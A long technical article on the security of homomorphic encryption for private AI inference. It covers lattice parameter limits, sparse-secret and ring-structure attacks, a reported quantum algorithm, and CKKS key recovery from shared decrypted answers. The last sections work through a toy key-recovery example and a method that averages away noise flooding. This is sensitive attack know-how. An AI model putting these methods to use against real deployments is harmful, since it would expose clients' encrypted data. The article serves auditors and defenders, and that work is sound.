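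The estimator also omits some attacks, including several hybrid ones. Bossuat and colleagues dropped their separate tables for quantum attackers because quantum computers would speed up the block step only mildly, even on very optimistic assumptions. They also treat Ring-LWE as plain LWE. In theory, Anthropic's quantum algorithm weakens the case for doing so, but NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three researchers who reviewed the algorithm found it completely impractical.

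### How large the modulus may be

The condition on δ depends on log q divided by N, so a deeper network, which needs a larger q, reduces security if N stays the same. The error in a fresh encryption stays at about 3, which is smaller relative to a larger q and makes the equations easier to solve. A designer who needs a larger q therefore has to raise N to keep the same security level. Bossuat and colleagues give the largest log₂ q for each N, for a secret with coefficients drawn evenly from −1, 0 and 1 and an error with standard deviation 3.19.

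| Ring degree N | 128-bit | 192-bit | 256-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 214 | 147 | 114 |
| 16,384 | 430 | 297 | 230 |
| 32,768 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
| 65,536 | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

N is a power of two in these schemes, so a design that exceeds the limit for its N by one bit has to double N. Every basic operation then takes more than twice as long, and the evaluation keys grow too. In return, each ciphertext holds twice as many numbers.

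### A transformer layer in CKKS

To choose N, the designer first counts levels. The count below is for one simplified transformer layer that uses the softmax method Lim and colleagues describe.

| Step | Levels |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the query, key and value weights | 1 |
| Multiply queries by keys | 1 |
| Exponential, by seven squarings | 7 |
| Reciprocal, four rounds of two multiplications | 8 |
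| Multiply the exponential by the reciprocal | 1 |
| Multiply the attention weights by the values | 1 |
| Multiply by the output weights | 1 |
| Feed-forward part: two weight matrices and a polynomial of degree 7 | 5 |
| Total | 25 |

Real layers also normalise their inputs, which adds several more levels. Even without normalisation, 32 layers take 800 levels. At 58 bits per level, the modulus would have more than 46,000 bits, and extrapolating from the table gives an N of about two million. The server therefore has to bootstrap, which also uses levels.

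Bossuat and colleagues publish a suitable parameter set made with the open-source library OpenFHE. It has N = 65,536 and 25 levels of 58 bits above a base of 60 bits, and log₂ Q, the size of the largest ciphertext modulus, is 1,511. Bootstrapping takes 19 of the levels: 3 to rearrange the numbers inside the ciphertext, 13 for the approximate sine, and 3 to undo the rearrangement. That leaves 6 for the network.

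The limit in the table does not apply to Q alone. The evaluation keys contain P·s², so the client has to create them modulo P·Q, where P is the *special modulus*. An attacker sees these keys and can attack whichever equations are easiest, and those with the larger modulus are easier. In this set P has 180 bits, which makes the total

1,511 + 180 = 1,691 bits.

The limit for N = 65,536 at the 128-bit level is 1,747 bits, so the set passes. The hand estimate above gives about 2¹³⁵ operations at 1,691 bits and 2¹³⁰ at the limit. One more level would bring the total to 1,749 bits, over the limit. A design that floods its answers with noise before anyone shares them also needs additional modulus for the noise. A customer who requires 192-bit security needs N = 131,072.

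With six usable levels, the server refreshes its ciphertexts about four times per layer, or about 133 times in a row over 32 layers. Each refresh has an average error of about 2⁻¹². Errors of that size did no measurable harm in simulations by Park and colleagues, but errors from successive refreshes can build up. The unknown multiple of q₀ also has a chance of about 2⁻³⁸ of falling outside the range of the sine approximation, which would ruin the result.

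The server can split a ciphertext into several pieces, or digits, before applying an evaluation key. Using more digits allows a smaller P and leaves more bits for levels, but it makes the key larger, because the key contains one ciphertext modulo P·Q for every digit. In this parameter set, each of those ciphertexts takes about 28 megabytes, and the server needs a separate key for every shift distance it uses.

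### TFHE has two problems to check

TFHE fixes the modulus, usually at 2⁶⁴, and reaches its security level by increasing the noise. Ciphertexts are ordinarily plain LWE encryptions with a small dimension n, because bootstrapping takes one step for each of the n secret coefficients. During bootstrapping, the server works with ring ciphertexts, whose dimension is the ring degree N times a small number k. The scheme therefore has two secrets, and the evaluation keys encrypt each under the other. An attacker who recovers either secret can decrypt the messages, so the security level depends on whichever secret is easier to recover.

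One parameter set that Bossuat and colleagues take from Zama's TFHE-rs library, for four-bit messages, has n = 841 in the LWE part and N = 2,048 with k = 1 in the ring part. The standard deviation of the noise is 2^45.72 in the LWE part and 2^15.68 in the ring part. Their table of minimum noise for binary secrets lists 2^47.4 at dimension 750 and 2^44.3 at 870, so the minimum at 841 is near 2^45. The minimum at dimension 2,048 is 2^13.7, so both parts have more noise than the minimum.

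Adding noise increases security, but too much makes decryption fail. This parameter set has a failure probability of 2⁻⁶⁴ for each bootstrapping. Ballandras and colleagues replace the usual bell-shaped noise with nearly uniform noise, which is easier to generate when several parties create a key together. They ran the estimator and found very little change in security, which they put at slightly more than 128 bits.

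### Sparse secrets

Many CKKS implementations use a *sparse* secret instead of the kind the table assumes. Only a small fixed number h of its coefficients are 1 or −1, and the rest are 0. According to *Practical FHE Parameters Against Lattice Attacks*, they do this because a smaller secret causes less noise in multiplications and makes bootstrapping more efficient. The unknown multiple of q₀ grows with the number of nonzero coefficients, so the sine must be accurate over a wider range when the secret is dense. The dense secret in the example above needs 512 periods on either side of zero, but a sparse one needs far fewer, which saves a few levels.

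A secret that is mostly zeros is easier to guess. With N = 65,536, a modulus of 1,747 bits and h = 64, an attacker can pick a fifth of the positions at random and assume they are all 0, which is right with probability 0.8⁶⁴, or about 2⁻²¹. If the assumption is right, the remaining problem has only 52,429 unknowns with the same modulus, and by the same arithmetic as before, solving it takes about 2¹⁰³ operations instead of 2¹³⁰. Repeating this 2²¹ times takes about 2¹²⁴ operations in total. Even this crude attack removes six bits of security, and with h = 32, a similar attack that guesses half the positions takes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ operations.

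Better hybrid attacks do one lattice reduction and test many guesses against it, using *meet-in-the-middle* search, which splits a guess into halves and looks for halves that match. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for both the search and the statistical test in *An Improved Hybrid Dual Attack on LWE with Sparse Secrets*. Their attack puts the security of an accelerated version of BGV, published in 2024, as much as 18 bits below its claimed level. They also argue that, for typical homomorphic encryption parameters, the attack avoids the disputed assumption behind some dual attacks.

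Bossuat and colleagues left sparse secrets out of the published limits because the estimator could not yet calculate how much computation many of the attacks that exploit sparseness require. In *The Security of SPARSE_ENCAPSULATED vs UNIFORM_TERNARY*, a thread on OpenFHE's support forum, a user who had gained ten bits of precision with a sparse setting asked whether the security stays the same with all other parameters unchanged. The reply was that the limits are lower for sparse secrets, and that the security level in this case depends on log₂ PQ for h = 192.

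The setting in that thread uses a newer technique that keeps the main secret fairly dense and switches a ciphertext to a much sparser one only for the start of bootstrapping. The ciphertext modulus is smallest then, so the sparse secret has to withstand attack only at a small q. As with TFHE, there are two problems to check, one for each secret.

An auditor can check the key-generation settings for sparse secrets, but should also generate a key and count its nonzero coefficients. On the same forum, ujinnam pointed out in *CKKS KeyGen and bootstrapping* that OpenFHE's code appeared to draw secrets with h = 16, although its documentation gave 64. The reply called this a bug. If the count is well below two thirds of N, the ordinary table doesn't apply, and the operator should provide a security estimate that includes the hybrid attacks.

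### Forgotten moduli and old tables

A designer who fits Q to the table's limit but leaves out P ends up with less security than the service advertises. If Q uses the full 1,747 bits and P adds 180, the total is 1,927 bits, and the hand estimate falls from 2¹³⁰ to about 2¹¹⁷. A typical sign of this mistake is a specification that gives a single figure called "log q" just under the limit. The auditor should ask for the complete list of moduli, including the special ones, and add up their sizes in bits.

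Using an old table is less harmful by itself. At N = 32,768 and the 128-bit level, the community's first security paper, from 2018, allowed a modulus of 881 bits, while the 2024 table allows 868. The larger modulus reduces security by about two bits. But the 2018 tables stop at N = 32,768, and doubling the last value to estimate one for N = 65,536 gives 1,762 bits, which is over the current limit. The 2018 tables also have no entries for secrets made of zeros and ones, which TFHE uses.

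A library can apply these tables without the designer noticing. When Bossuat and colleagues reviewed the main libraries in 2024, OpenFHE and Microsoft's SEAL still took their limits from the 2018 paper, while Lattigo let users set their own parameters and checked only that the scheme would work with them. The limits 881, 438 and 218 in a configuration file point to the 2018 tables. A security level reported without the estimator's version and cost model is also a warning sign, because nobody can repeat the calculation.

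Bossuat and colleagues used the August 27, 2024 version of the estimator and published their scripts. An auditor can rerun the scripts with the current version and the service's own parameters, which is better than relying on any printed table.

### Standards at the end of 2026

The 2018 and 2024 papers are community recommendations and not formal standards. HomomorphicEncryption.org's security working group is now preparing guidance on sparse secrets.

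ISO and IEC are writing a five-part standard, numbered 28033. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 1* defines the general concepts, security models and hardness assumptions. It does not cover checking that the server computed the function correctly, so conformity would not meet the service's third requirement. Part 2 covers BGV and BFV, and national members have finished voting on the draft. Part 3 covers approximate numbers, so it matters most for CKKS. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a final draft in *Information security* (2026). Part 4, which covers TFHE, went to a second draft, and voting on it closed on February 19, 2026. Part 5, on switching between schemes, was listed as only a working draft.

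Parts 2 and 4 also specify how to select parameters for various security levels. Until the final texts are published, vendors can claim conformity only with a draft of 28033.

The US standards agency NIST has a separate project on threshold cryptography, and its January 2026 call for submissions includes a category for fully homomorphic encryption. By October, NIST had held three rounds of preview talks, and five teams had entered that category. One is Zama's, with TFHE. Another brings together developers of OpenFHE, Lattigo and a third library, and plans to describe all four main schemes and to estimate security with the Lattice Estimator (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *PANTHERIA*).

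The teams still have to submit full packages with specifications, code and test results, which will give outsiders detailed parameters to attack. Brandao (2026), in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, announced October as the submission date, but NIST later put off confirming the deadlines until after the third round of talks. As Ballandras and colleagues point out, the packages will not become a NIST standard, although NIST's report on them may recommend next steps.

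## Judging the Ring-LWE assumption

An inference server receives the ciphertexts and evaluation keys, which are all an attacker would need later. Its owner, or a thief who copies its disks, can keep them for years and attack them once better algorithms or machines exist. Whoever recovers the secret key in 2050 can read every prompt and answer encrypted under it in 2026. This strategy is called *harvest now, decrypt later*, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. An eavesdropper on web traffic has to intercept the data first, but an inference server receives it as part of the service.

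Switching to a new encryption scheme after the old one is broken protects only future messages, whereas users of a broken signature scheme can move to another and revoke the old keys. The estimates in the previous section show how much work the best attack known today would take, but a client whose medical history must stay private for fifty years also has to judge how far attacks will improve. In 2026, researchers found several ways to exploit the structure of the ring.

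### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

Anthropic published its quantum algorithm on November 30 with three other theoretical papers on lattices. It credits the attack to unreleased Claude models, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The algorithm works on power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which BFV, CKKS and TFHE normally use and whose degree n is a power of two. *Module-LWE* generalises Ring-LWE from one secret polynomial to k, where k is called the *rank*, so Ring-LWE has rank 1.

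The panel of cryptographers that reviewed the papers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It is about

n^(poly(k)·log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k, and the formula leaves out factors that are polynomial in the length of the input. For a fixed rank this is *quasi-polynomial*: it grows faster than any fixed power of n, but much more slowly than the exponential cost of the attacks in the previous section. The algorithm solves only some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Anthropic also published its main claims in the proof checker Lean 4, Root.cz reports.

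CIRG estimates that the new algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. These are the smallest versions of two US standards that use Module-LWE, one for exchanging keys and one for signatures. NPR gave the same figure as a number of quantum bits, but CIRG counts operations. Older attacks on these standards need vastly less computation. CIRG expects improvements to the new algorithm soon but leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed at practical sizes.

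Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the basis of plain LWE, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not. Its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. A failed search is usually weak evidence, but this one deserves some weight because Anthropic's models had just found a surprising attack on structured lattices.

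### What it means for large rings

ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising k while keeping n fixed at 256. CIRG points out that the speed-up applies as n grows. The homomorphic encryption schemes CKKS and BFV have rank 1 and gain both depth and security by raising n, to 65,536 or more, so they look more exposed than ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This is an inference from the formula, as CIRG's cost estimate covers only those two standards.

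The table below shows how a service with an 868-bit modulus would be exposed if it doubled its ring degree N to gain security. The middle column uses the hand estimate from the previous section. The last column gives the new algorithm's running time as 2^(c·(log₂ N)²), where c is an unspecified constant.

| Ring degree N | Older lattice attacks | New quantum algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 2¹³⁰ | 2^(225c) |
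| 65,536 | 2²⁸⁶ | 2^(256c) |
| 131,072 | 2⁶⁵⁰ | 2^(289c) |

Each doubling of N more than doubles the exponent for the older attacks. For the new attack, successive doublings raise the exponent by about 14% and then 13%. Larger rings are still harder to break with the new attack, but increasing N, the usual way to add security, helps much less against it.

The cost then depends on c. At n = 256, (log₂ n)² is 64, so a cost above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ means that c is more than 15.6 for ML-KEM-512, which has rank 2. With the same c at rank 1, an attack at N = 65,536 would take more than 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ operations. But c falls as the rank falls. If it fell as the fourth power of the rank, it could be as low as about 1, and the attack could take about 2²⁵⁰ operations. Neither number is an estimate of a real attack, and both are far out of reach, but they show that ML-KEM's large margin cannot simply be carried over to CKKS.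 The algorithm would take fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations at N = 65,536 only if c were below 0.5.

Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits writes that the modulus and the error, along with the rank, have an outsized effect on whether an attack succeeds (Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). ML-KEM works modulo 3,329, a 12-bit number, while the CKKS parameters in the previous section have a total modulus of 1,691 bits and an error of about 3. If a small error relative to the modulus helps the new algorithm as it helps the older attacks, homomorphic encryption gives the attacker better conditions than the standards do on all three. An operator that promises long-term secrecy should therefore show an estimate of the computation needed to attack its own N, modulus and error, rather than cite CIRG's figure for ML-KEM.

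An attacker who stores ciphertexts today would still need a very large quantum computer and a much better version of the algorithm. The cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

### Earlier alarms

Two earlier claims would have been more serious if correct, because they also applied to plain LWE. In April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a quantum algorithm that would solve LWE in polynomial time for certain ratios of modulus to noise. Eight days after the paper's date, Chen withdrew the claim because of a bug that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026), a survey of quantum threats to lattices, concludes that even a working version would not have applied to any parameters in use.

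In August 2026, Simon claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* to have an efficient way to recover a hidden number from many quantum states. Earlier work had shown that such an algorithm would also solve lattice problems. Within days, Daniel Apon found that one of the paper's lemmas is false. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then published a theorem that the algorithm discards too much information to recover the hidden number in polynomial time. The theorem's main bound was checked in Lean. Simon has not withdrawn the claim and argued in October that the theorem misdescribes what the algorithm keeps. Fernandez examined this reply and found that the obstacle remains.

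Attacks that exploit lattice structure have held up better. Between 2014 and 2017, as Fernandez recounts, quantum algorithms broke several schemes that relied on ideal lattices with a short generator, a special kind of structured lattice. Researchers extended the method to all ideal lattices in cyclotomic rings, where it finds fairly short vectors, though not nearly short enough to threaten Ring-LWE. Anthropic's algorithm belongs to this line of work, so a withdrawal like Chen's is unlikely.

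### Classical attacks that use the ring

Attackers can also exploit the ring without a quantum computer. Take a Ring-LWE equation b = −a·s + e and multiply it by X:

X·b = −a·(X·s) + X·e.

The public polynomial a is unchanged, but the secret is now X·s, a shifted copy of s. In the toy example from the first section, s = 1 − X becomes 1 + X, because X² = −1. Repeating the step gives N related problems, and a single computationally intensive lattice reduction on a can be used for all of them.

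The ring structure helps attackers most when the secret is sparse. A hybrid attack guesses which coefficients of the secret are 0, and the ring provides N shifted copies of the secret, so the attacker can test each guess N times after a single lattice reduction. In *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, Ogilvie (2026) found that such attacks reduce the security of sparse-secret Ring-LWE by up to 15 bits compared with estimates that ignore the ring. For ML-KEM, whose secrets are not sparse, the gap was 2 to 3 bits.

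Hou and Jiang (2026), in *Careful with the Ring*, developed the idea independently and applied it to 16 recent sparse parameter sets for homomorphic encryption. Their attack needs up to 2^13 times less computation than the best earlier one, and it puts 12 of the 16 sets below the 128-bit security their designers intended. On benchmark problems that others had already broken, it was 17 to 114 times faster than the previous best method.

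For a service running today, this matters more than the quantum algorithm. By the hand estimate, a designer has to shrink the modulus by roughly 170 bits to regain 13 bits of security, which uses up about three of the 25 levels in the CKKS example. The 2024 advice to treat Ring-LWE as plain LWE no longer works for sparse secrets, so an auditor should ask whether the operator's estimate includes the shifted copies.

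Lattice reduction itself has not become faster in these rings. Ducas, Engelberts and de Perthuis (2025) analysed a version of BKZ adapted to module lattices and found that it gains nothing over ordinary BKZ in power-of-two cyclotomic rings, while it gives a subexponential speed-up in all other cyclotomic rings. This was an argument for power-of-two rings in 2025, but Anthropic's algorithm attacked those rings a year later.

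CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI published the refutation on October 26 with a proof checked in Lean. The classical algorithms in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) illustrate how small the improvement over exponential time can be. They solve structured problems with small secrets and errors in time 2^O(n/ln ln n), and may need as much memory. The divisor ln ln N rises only from 2.2 at N = 8,192 to 2.5 at N = 131,072. Such a formula gives almost no information about running time at practical sizes, because the constants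 hidden in the O matter far more than the divisor.

### What a designer can do

Official advice is of limited help in judging Ring-LWE. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, but didn't specify which systems the AI companies' findings affect, according to InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026). The algorithm suite it wants them to adopt includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the agency is still steering users towards structured lattices. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography from recent advances in AI. The NSA's list of actions, as reported in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, includes items on key inventories, signatures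 and firmware, but nothing on computing with encrypted data.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. This is easy for key exchange, because the two sides can derive one key from two. An inference server, however, has to compute on the ciphertext, so it would first have to remove any second layer of ordinary encryption. A hybrid connection protects the client's data from eavesdroppers on the way to the server, but adds no protection against the server.

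The simplest precaution is to add security margin. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued in October that AI-driven mathematics had a good chance of seriously weakening lattice-based encryption within two years, and advised using larger parameters (CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*). Moving the CKKS example from 128 to 192 bits, which requires N = 131,072, would comfortably absorb the loss of another 13 bits to a classical attack. Against the quantum algorithm, it raises the exponent only from 256c to 289c. A dense secret is the better first step because it removes most of the advantage that the shifted copies give, though it uses up a few levels in bootstrapping.

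Deleting evaluation keys promptly helps because they are easier to attack than the ciphertexts. If the server deletes the keys at the end of a session and a thief later steals only archived ciphertexts, the hand estimate for the CKKS example rises from 2¹³⁵ to about 2¹⁵². A client can go further by encrypting its prompt with a much smaller modulus and letting the server bootstrap before it starts work. None of this binds a dishonest operator, since clients can't check that a server has deleted anything. Using fresh keys for each patient or project at least forces an attacker to repeat the full attack for every key, but the client must upload a new set of evaluation keys each time.

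Being able to replace the scheme limits the damage once someone finds a better attack. In practice, the operator keeps the original model and a compiler that can regenerate the encrypted version for a different N, ring or scheme, so that nobody has to rebuild polynomial approximations by hand. The NSA also says that systems need spare processing power and memory for future algorithms, which is a serious demand here because a larger N slows down every operation.

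### Giving up the ring

Plain LWE does not have this ring structure. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Buterin thinks the result in the November papers affects efficient schemes such as BFV and CKKS but not GSW (Gentry-Sahai-Waters), which is based on plain LWE. He describes GSW as very inefficient.

TFHE falls in between. Its ordinary ciphertexts are plain LWE encryptions, but its bootstrapping relies on Ring-LWE, and an attacker who solves the ring problem also gets the plain LWE secret. TFHE's ring degree is 2,048, much closer to the sizes in the standards than CKKS's 65,536, so the asymptotic speed-up has less effect. But by the formula, the new algorithm's running time also falls as the ring shrinks, to 2^(121c) at this degree. The formula alone isn't enough to tell which scheme is more secure.

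In GSW, a ciphertext is a matrix C that satisfies C·s = m·s + e, where s is the secret list, m the message and e a small error. The server multiplies two messages by multiplying their matrices:

C₁·C₂·s = C₁·(m₂·s + e₂) = m₁m₂·s + m₂·e₁ + C₁·e₂.

The result has the same form as before and encrypts m₁m₂. It has no s² term, so the server needs no key for multiplication. The last term stays small only if the entries of C₁ are small. GSW ensures this by writing every number in binary, which makes the matrices much larger. With TFHE's dimension of 841 and 64-bit numbers, one ciphertext is a table of about 54,000 by 54,000 bits, or 360 megabytes, and it typically encrypts a single bit. Multiplying two of them takes on the order of a trillion additions.

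Running CKKS itself on plain LWE would be worse. Its multiplication key would have to encrypt the product of every pair of coefficients of s, about two billion products at a dimension of 65,536. Each encryption takes 65,537 numbers of 1,691 bits, so the key would take up about 30 petabytes. The ring version needs 28 megabytes for each digit of the key. The client could cut the upload to hundreds of gigabytes by sending short seeds instead of the random numbers, but the server would still have to regenerate and process those numbers. Each basic ciphertext would also hold one number instead of 32,768.

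A compromise is to use a smaller ring and a higher rank, as ML-KEM does. The keys and ciphertexts grow with the rank, and so does the new algorithm's exponent. It is uncertain how much protection this gives, because Module-LWE of rank k with modulus q reduces to Ring-LWE with modulus qᵏ, as Fernandez notes. An algorithm that solved Ring-LWE at every modulus and noise level would therefore solve the higher-rank problem too.

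With this much overhead, plain LWE is realistic for a calculation with a few multiplications, such as checking several encrypted values against a limit. If a client wants a language model to process patient records that must stay secret for fifty years, and will not rely on Ring-LWE, it has to run the model on its own machines or remove identifying details from the records before encrypting them.

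## Keeping the key safe when decrypted results are shared

The last two sections covered how hard it is to find the secret key from ciphertexts and evaluation keys. If a client also shares its decrypted answers, an attacker has more information, and in CKKS a single decrypted answer can be enough to compute the key.

### How answers leave the client

IND-CPA security suits a doctor who reads the summary of her patient's history and keeps it to herself, but in practice she often has reason to share some of it.

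| Occasion | Who sees the result | What gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | the operator | whether the answer looked right |
| Support ticket | the operator | the text, and perhaps a log of the raw decrypted numbers |
| Published output | anyone | text or figures |
| Tool call | another service, sometimes the operator's own | text or figures |
| Key shared by several users | everyone who receives the joint result | often a whole list of figures |

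OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* gives an example of the last row, in which several data owners encrypt their records under one public key and receive a model trained on all of them. If the host trains the model in CKKS without extra protection, any owner may be able to recover the secret key from the decrypted model and then decrypt the others' records.

The risk to the key depends on how precise the shared result is. A language model's client decrypts a list of scores but usually shares only the text chosen from them, which doesn't contain the scores' last digits, where the noise is. When a service returns numbers, such as a risk score or an embedding, the client exposes those digits if it forwards the results in full. A debugging log of the raw scores also exposes them. Encrypting the chosen token for the next round doesn't create this risk, because the server receives a fresh ciphertext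 and no decrypted value.

### Solving for the key

Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published the attack in 2021. A CKKS client computes b + a·s and gets m + e, the message with its noise. Call this value d. If the client publishes d, anyone who has the ciphertext (a, b) can compute

a·s = d − b (mod q).

These are the Ring-LWE equations without the noise, so Gaussian elimination solves them. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models on several parties' encrypted data, notes in its security analysis that the attacker doesn't need to know the message.

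The toy ciphertext from the first section had a = 417 + 862X and b = 23 + 754X. A CKKS client decrypts it to 302 + 199X and reports 3.02 and 1.99. The attacker multiplies these by 100 and subtracts b, which leaves 279 − 555X, or 279 + 445X after wrapping. Write the unknown secret as s = u + vX. Since X² = −1, the product a·s gives two equations modulo 1000:

417u − 862v = 279

862u + 417v = 445

Multiplying the top equation by 417 and the bottom one by 862, then adding them, removes v and leaves 933u = 933, so u = 1. The bottom equation then gives 417v = −417, so v = −1. The recovered secret, 1 − X, is correct. A BFV client would have rounded the same ciphertext to 3 and 2 and revealed nothing about the noise.

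In a real system, one ciphertext gives N equations for the N unknown coefficients. If *a* has no inverse, the attacker needs a few more answers. According to Li, Micciancio and colleagues in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, the 2021 attack recovered the full key when the server did only a trivial computation. For more general computations, it broke the stronger security definition that the 2021 paper introduced.

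The developers of PALISADE, the library that OpenFHE later replaced, learned of the attack before publication and released a version that adds noise to decrypted results. Baiyu Li ran the original attacks against that version, and they failed.

### A game with decryption

The definition is called *IND-CPA-D*, where the D stands for decryption. As in the IND-CPA game, a referee generates the keys and secretly flips a coin. The referee now also keeps a table in which each row holds a left message, a right message and a ciphertext. The attacker can make three kinds of request:

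- *Encrypt.* The attacker submits two messages. The referee encrypts the left or the right one, depending on the coin, and adds a row.
- *Evaluate.* The attacker names a function and some rows. The referee applies the function to the left messages, the right messages and the ciphertexts, and adds the results as a new row.
- *Decrypt.* The attacker names a row. The referee decrypts its ciphertext if the two messages in that row are equal, and refuses otherwise.

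If decryption were not refused when the two messages differ, the attacker could ask for it and learn which one was encrypted. When the messages are equal, the attacker already knows what the decryption should be. With an exact scheme it therefore learns nothing new, and Li and Micciancio proved that any exact scheme that is IND-CPA secure is also IND-CPA-D secure. CKKS decryption also returns the noise, which the attacker could not have computed. The attacker can submit the pair (0, 0), ask for the decryption, receive the noise e, solve for the secret key s and then read every other row.

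In a weaker version, *KR-D*, the attacker wins only by finding the whole key. In both versions the attacker is semi-honest, since every ciphertext comes from the referee. A server that makes up its own ciphertexts is more dangerous, and the next section covers that case.

### How much noise hides the noise

The usual defence is noise flooding, as in the joint decryption described in the second section. The client adds a random error f and releases m + e + f. The attacker can still subtract b, but its equations now contain f.

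The error f has to be much larger than e. The goal is that m + e + f should look almost exactly like m + f, which an attacker who knows m could produce without any help from the client. Li and colleagues take the method from differential privacy. Let t be an upper bound on e, and σ the standard deviation of f. Shifting a bell curve by t changes it by a measurable amount, t²/(2σ²), and the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to this amount and to the number of answers k that it sees. Reducing the advantage to 2⁻ˢ takes

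σ = √(24·k·N) · 2^(s/2) · t.

The parameter s can be smaller than the 128 bits of security that designers require of the encryption. A faster computer or a better algorithm may break a stored ciphertext, but neither helps an attacker with an answer whose noise hides almost everything, so Li and colleagues suggest that s = 64 may be enough in some applications. The table gives the precision, in bits, that flooding uses up for ring degrees up to 32,768.

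| s | 1 shared answer | 1,024 shared answers | 32,768 shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| 64 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| 128 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 81.3 |

In the CKKS parameter set used earlier, with N = 65,536, each refresh leaves an average error of about 2⁻¹². Flooding for 1,024 shared answers at s = 64 takes 47.3 bits at this ring degree, so the released numbers would have an error of about 2³⁵, while the true values lie between −1 and 1. To share figures accurate to 2⁻⁸, the client would need a computation accurate to about 2⁻⁵⁵ before flooding, which is 43 bits more precision than this parameter set provides. The operator would have to use larger moduli and more precise bootstrapping, which slows down every query, including those whose answers nobody shares. For a language model, sharing only the text is much easier.

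Some systems add far less noise. The implementation of *HE-OFT* adds flooding noise eight times as large as the noise in a fresh encryption, a factor taken from the test code of its software library. That is 3 bits, compared with 47 in the table. According to the paper's security analysis, repeated queries can average the added noise away. If fresh noise has a standard deviation of 3.2, the flooding noise has one of about 26. Averaging 65,536 decryptions of the same ciphertext reduces that to 0.1, and rounding to whole numbers then removes nearly all of the rest.

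Li and colleagues also show that a much smaller flood can't meet the definition. Their proof requires roughly s/2 bits, and they describe an attack that works if the flood has much less than s/4 bits. *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) shows that less noise is enough if the goal is only to prevent key recovery. The division that follows each CKKS multiplication causes a rounding error that depends linearly on the secret key. Ogilvie treats this error as a hint about the key and shows that finding the key stays hard even with the hint. Where this kind of error dominates, as little as two bits of lost precision can be enough. This may not hold for a bootstrapped answer, because bootstrapping adds other errors.

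Rounding is the other defence. A client that reports 3.0 instead of 3.02 drops the digit that contains the noise. But if the true value is 3.04 and the noise is 0.02, the client reports 3.1 instead of 3.0, and an attacker who knows the true value learns something about the noise. Each additional bit the client drops halves the chance of this. *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Nürnberger, 2024) presents a truncated CKKS that rounds off the bits affected by noise. It meets the definition for a limited number of decryptions, with a modest loss of efficiency.

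### Estimating the noise wrongly

Flooding works only if t bounds the noise. A strict bound assumes that errors always add up in the worst possible way, which leads to very large parameters, so library developers prefer estimates of typical noise. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, by Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, describes the options, and Li and colleagues give further details. The table shows what the main libraries do to a CKKS result that the client intends to share.

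| Library | Protection |
|---|---|
| SEAL | none, and the documentation advises against sharing |
| HElib | adds noise as large as a tracked error bound, and the caller can ask for more |
| HEAAN | adds noise of a size that the caller chooses |
| Lattigo | rounds to a precision that the caller chooses |
| OpenFHE | adds noise in proportion to an estimate from a trial run, or to noise measured during decryption |

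In three of the five libraries, the application developer decides how much protection the key gets. HElib's default noise is about as large as the error bound, far below what the formula requires.

Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, attacked OpenFHE's trial-run estimate. When a server adds T independent ciphertexts, their errors partly cancel and the noise grows by a factor of about √T, but when it adds the same ciphertext T times, the noise grows by a factor of T. The client bases its estimate on T independent ciphertexts, and the attacker uses one ciphertext T times. The error in the released value is then T·e + f, where e is the ciphertext's error and f is the flooding noise, scaled to √T. Dividing by T gives e + f/T, which approaches e as T grows.

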